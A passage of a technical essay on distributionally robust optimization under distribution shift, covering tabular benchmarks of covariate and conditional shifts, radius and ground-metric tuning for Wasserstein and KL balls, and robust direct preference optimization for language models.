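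The table shows the results of applying this method to the best XGBoost model for each of seven shifts. The last column gives the share of the variation in target accuracy, across all 22 methods and their settings, that a straight-line fit on source accuracy explains.

| Shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to changed relation | Target accuracy explained by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
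| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

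In 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs where performance dropped by more than 8 points, the changed relation between inputs and outcome caused over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues analysed 7,650 pairs from three data sets and also found that such changes are more common in tables. In images, changes in the inputs dominate. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that a table often leaves out something that affects the outcome, while an image usually shows what a person would need to label it.

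### Robust methods against ordinary training

The DRO methods did well on the address, taxi and age shifts and worse on the other four. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven settings. But they lost about as much accuracy from source to target as other methods did, so their advantage on the target may come from fitting the source better.

The comparison between DRO and XGBoost also varies the type of model as well as the training method, because the DRO methods trained neural networks. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a longer study by the same team, examines this more closely. Li and colleagues cite it under its 2026 journal title, *Rethinking distribution shifts*. A 2024 revision covers 60,000 configurations and concludes that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of hyperparameters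 affected performance more than the type of ball or its radius.

Namkoong's slides on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, report an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that differed in model type, distance, radius and validation method. Using trees helped far more than any choice of ball, and the effect of the ball changed with the outcome being predicted. DRO was also unreliable when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what it optimizes.

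One likely reason is that the worst-case distributions did not resemble real states. Namkoong describes a test in which tree ensembles were trained on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball. For health insurance, the lowest accuracy across 50 target states rose, but overall accuracy on the targets fell a lot. A user who cares only about the worst state might accept that trade-off, but most users would not.

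The ranking of models also depends on the data set. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five data sets by their mean and worst scores. The average worst score was 44.67 for a neural network trained by ERM, 46.03 for XGBoost and 47.52 for TabICL, a model pretrained on tables. But on the bank data, the neural network scored 42.03 and XGBoost 33.87.

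These results are a good reason to doubt that DRO helps by default, but they are weaker evidence against Wasserstein balls in particular. The lecture *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites the 2023 benchmark as evidence that DRO does not significantly improve on ERM, but that benchmark tested only reweighting. The longer study's conclusions are about robust methods as a group, and a poor average result does not rule out a gain from a ground metric that fits the shift.

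### When the relation changes

If the ground metric forbids label changes, the ball excludes any place with a different share of high earners. Even when the share is the same, the ball can represent a changed relation between inputs and labels only by moving inputs. Suppose half the population has profile A and label 1, and the other half has profile B and label 0. In the target, a tenth of each group has the opposite label. If the profiles are a distance D apart and labels cannot change, W1 is 0.1D, because a tenth of the probability has to move from one profile to the other. If the metric instead assigns a distance κ to a label change, W1 is the smaller of 0.1D and 0.1κ. When label changes are forbidden, the distance to the target therefore depends on how different the two profiles are, which may have nothing to do with why the labels differ in the target.

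A finite κ can bring the target into the ball without improving the model. The 2025 lecture gives the average rent of a one-bedroom flat as $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. If the table does not record the city, two flats with identical entries can have very different rents. If the ground metric adds κ for every dollar of difference in rent, the W1 distance between the cities is at least 2,025κ, regardless of the flats' other features, because κ times the rent is a 1-Lipschitz function.

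Choosing a radius that large would not favour lower predictions, because the ball also allows rents to rise. With absolute loss and unbounded data, a linear ERM model with ‖w‖_* below 1/κ already has the lowest possible penalty, so robust training returns the same model.

Reweighting can represent some of these changes with a small KL divergence. Suppose 30% of people with the same recorded profile earn over $50,000 in the source, and 15% do in the target. The KL divergence of the target from the source is 0.061 within this group. Reweighting works here because the data contain both outcomes for the same profile. If every person in the sample has a unique profile, reweighting cannot give anyone a different label.

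Adding the missing information may work better than either ball. Liu and colleagues found that many of the workers in Puerto Rico whose income the California model predicted badly had jobs that depend on communication. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, accuracy dropped by 2.1 points instead of 10.3. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota. In another test, adding 250 Puerto Rican examples from the group where the relation between inputs and income had changed most helped more than adding 250 chosen at random.

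### Tuning with and without the target

For each source-target pair, Liu and colleagues tried 200 hyperparameter settings for every method in the 2023 benchmark and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. As the table shows, source accuracy explains only 4% of the variation in target accuracy for the accident data, so a radius chosen by ordinary cross-validation may be little better than a random choice.

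On the shift from California to Puerto Rico, choosing the settings with validation data from the target substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. Choosing them by accuracy on the worst source subgroup, or by the gap between subgroups, made no significant difference compared with choosing by average source accuracy. A small labelled sample from the target was therefore more useful than a more cautious way of choosing settings from source data. A comparison is also unfair if the robust method's radius is chosen with target data while ERM's settings are chosen with source data.

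By contrast, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers 15 classification tasks, concludes that improving accuracy on the source is likely to improve accuracy on the target. The two benchmarks' results may differ because they contain different shifts. In the seven settings above, source accuracy was a good guide to target accuracy only when changes in the inputs dominated.

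Some popular tests also leave robust methods little room to improve on ERM, whatever neighbourhood they use. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in data sets such as Adult and COMPAS and tested it on the smallest. Its error was close to the lowest that XGBoost could reach when trained for that group.

The ground metric needs tuning too. Namkoong describes a case study on income, with people under 25 as the source and older people as the target. The Wasserstein adversary could change only the features that differed most between age groups, which is equivalent to assigning an infinite distance to changes in any other feature. The performance of a related method, which reweights the data, varied a lot with the features chosen. The features were also chosen using data from the target group, which a user may not have before deployment.

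### Preferences for language models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For a prompt s, a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta h}\bigr),\qquad h=\log\frac{P_\theta(a\mid s)}{P_0(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(b\mid s)}{P_0(b\mid s)}.$$

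P_θ is the model in training, P_0 is a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626 for a user who prefers a to b, and rises to 0.765 for a user who prefers b to a.

Users in another region or age group may have preferences that differ from those in the training data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) therefore minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein ball (WDPO) or a KL ball (KLDPO). Each data point is a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. Mandal and co-authors developed a total variation version at about the same time.

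In one experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, a public data set. ArmoRM, a network that scores responses, supplied the preferences. They then tested the models on objectives that differed from the training objective. WDPO and KLDPO used approximations that work with ordinary gradient descent, because an exact search for the worst case is impractical at this scale. Xu and colleagues report that standard DPO did worse when the training and test objectives differed, and that WDPO and KLDPO consistently outperformed it.

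This changes what counts as a good response, much like the relation shifts in the tabular benchmark. But networks provided the scores, and disagreement between scoring objectives may not resemble disagreement between people. Both versions succeeded, which suggests that the gain does not require moving data instead of reweighting it.

The theory shows only that the error in the robust parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, for models in which the log-probability of a response is linear in known features, up to a normalising constant. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data.

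### What a preference ball contains

The KL version can change only the weight of each recorded comparison. If 10% of the comparisons come from users who like short answers, raising their share to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.51. Reweighting therefore suits a minority already in the data, but it also gives more weight to comparisons that annotators mislabelled.

The Wasserstein version allows changes to the prompts, the responses or the label, depending on the ground metric. Forbidding label changes has less effect here than in a table of incomes, because the adversary can reverse a preference by swapping the two responses and leaving the label alone. If the metric adds up the distances that the two responses move, a swap moves the example by twice the distance between them. Reversing a tenth of the comparisons then shifts the dataset by a Wasserstein-1 distance of at most 0.2 times the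 average distance between the two responses in those pairs.

Reversing a preference therefore shifts the distribution least when the two responses are close together. This is reasonable if the metric reflects human judgement, since people probably disagree most about responses they find nearly equal. But WDPO's definition allows any metric, and a distance between words or their vector representations may not reflect human judgement. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose can be close in such a metric, although almost every reader would prefer the correct one. Users often disagree about length, yet a long and a short answer with the same content can be far apart.

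Rubner and colleagues could base their colour metric on experiments with human viewers. To give a text metric a similar basis, researchers would need to ask people which responses are close substitutes, then test whether those distances predict how often groups of users disagree. A higher score for WDPO would not show that they do, because a robust penalty can help even when its metric is a poor model of human judgement.

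### Ordered and spatial outcomes

In the taxi data, the whole drop in performance between New York and Bogotá came from a change in how ride duration depends on the inputs. Taxi rides look well suited to W1 because places, hours and durations all have natural distances, but a road-distance metric on the inputs would not describe slower traffic on a journey of the same length.

The benchmark's label also discards the order of the durations. Rides of 29 and 31 minutes have different labels, while rides of 31 and 90 minutes have the same one. A model that predicts duration in minutes could use a ground metric that includes duration. As with rents, though, the learner would also need some idea of the direction of the shift for the ball to improve predictions.

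In the inventory simulations by Li and colleagues, robust training helped or hurt depending on the direction of the shift and the radius. The simulations compared a Wasserstein ball with ERM and robust satisficing, but not with a KL ball. The 2023 tabular benchmark compared reweighting with ERM. Neither study shows whether W1 beats KL on real ordered data.

A fair comparison would use the same model for both balls and tune both radii on the same data. Numerically equal radii are not comparable, because a W1 radius is in units of the ground metric and a KL radius has no units. For electricity demand, one could train on one winter, choose each radius on the next and test on a third. ERM's settings should also be tuned on the second winter. Training another ERM model on the first two winters together would show whether the second winter's data are more useful for training than for choosing a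 radius.
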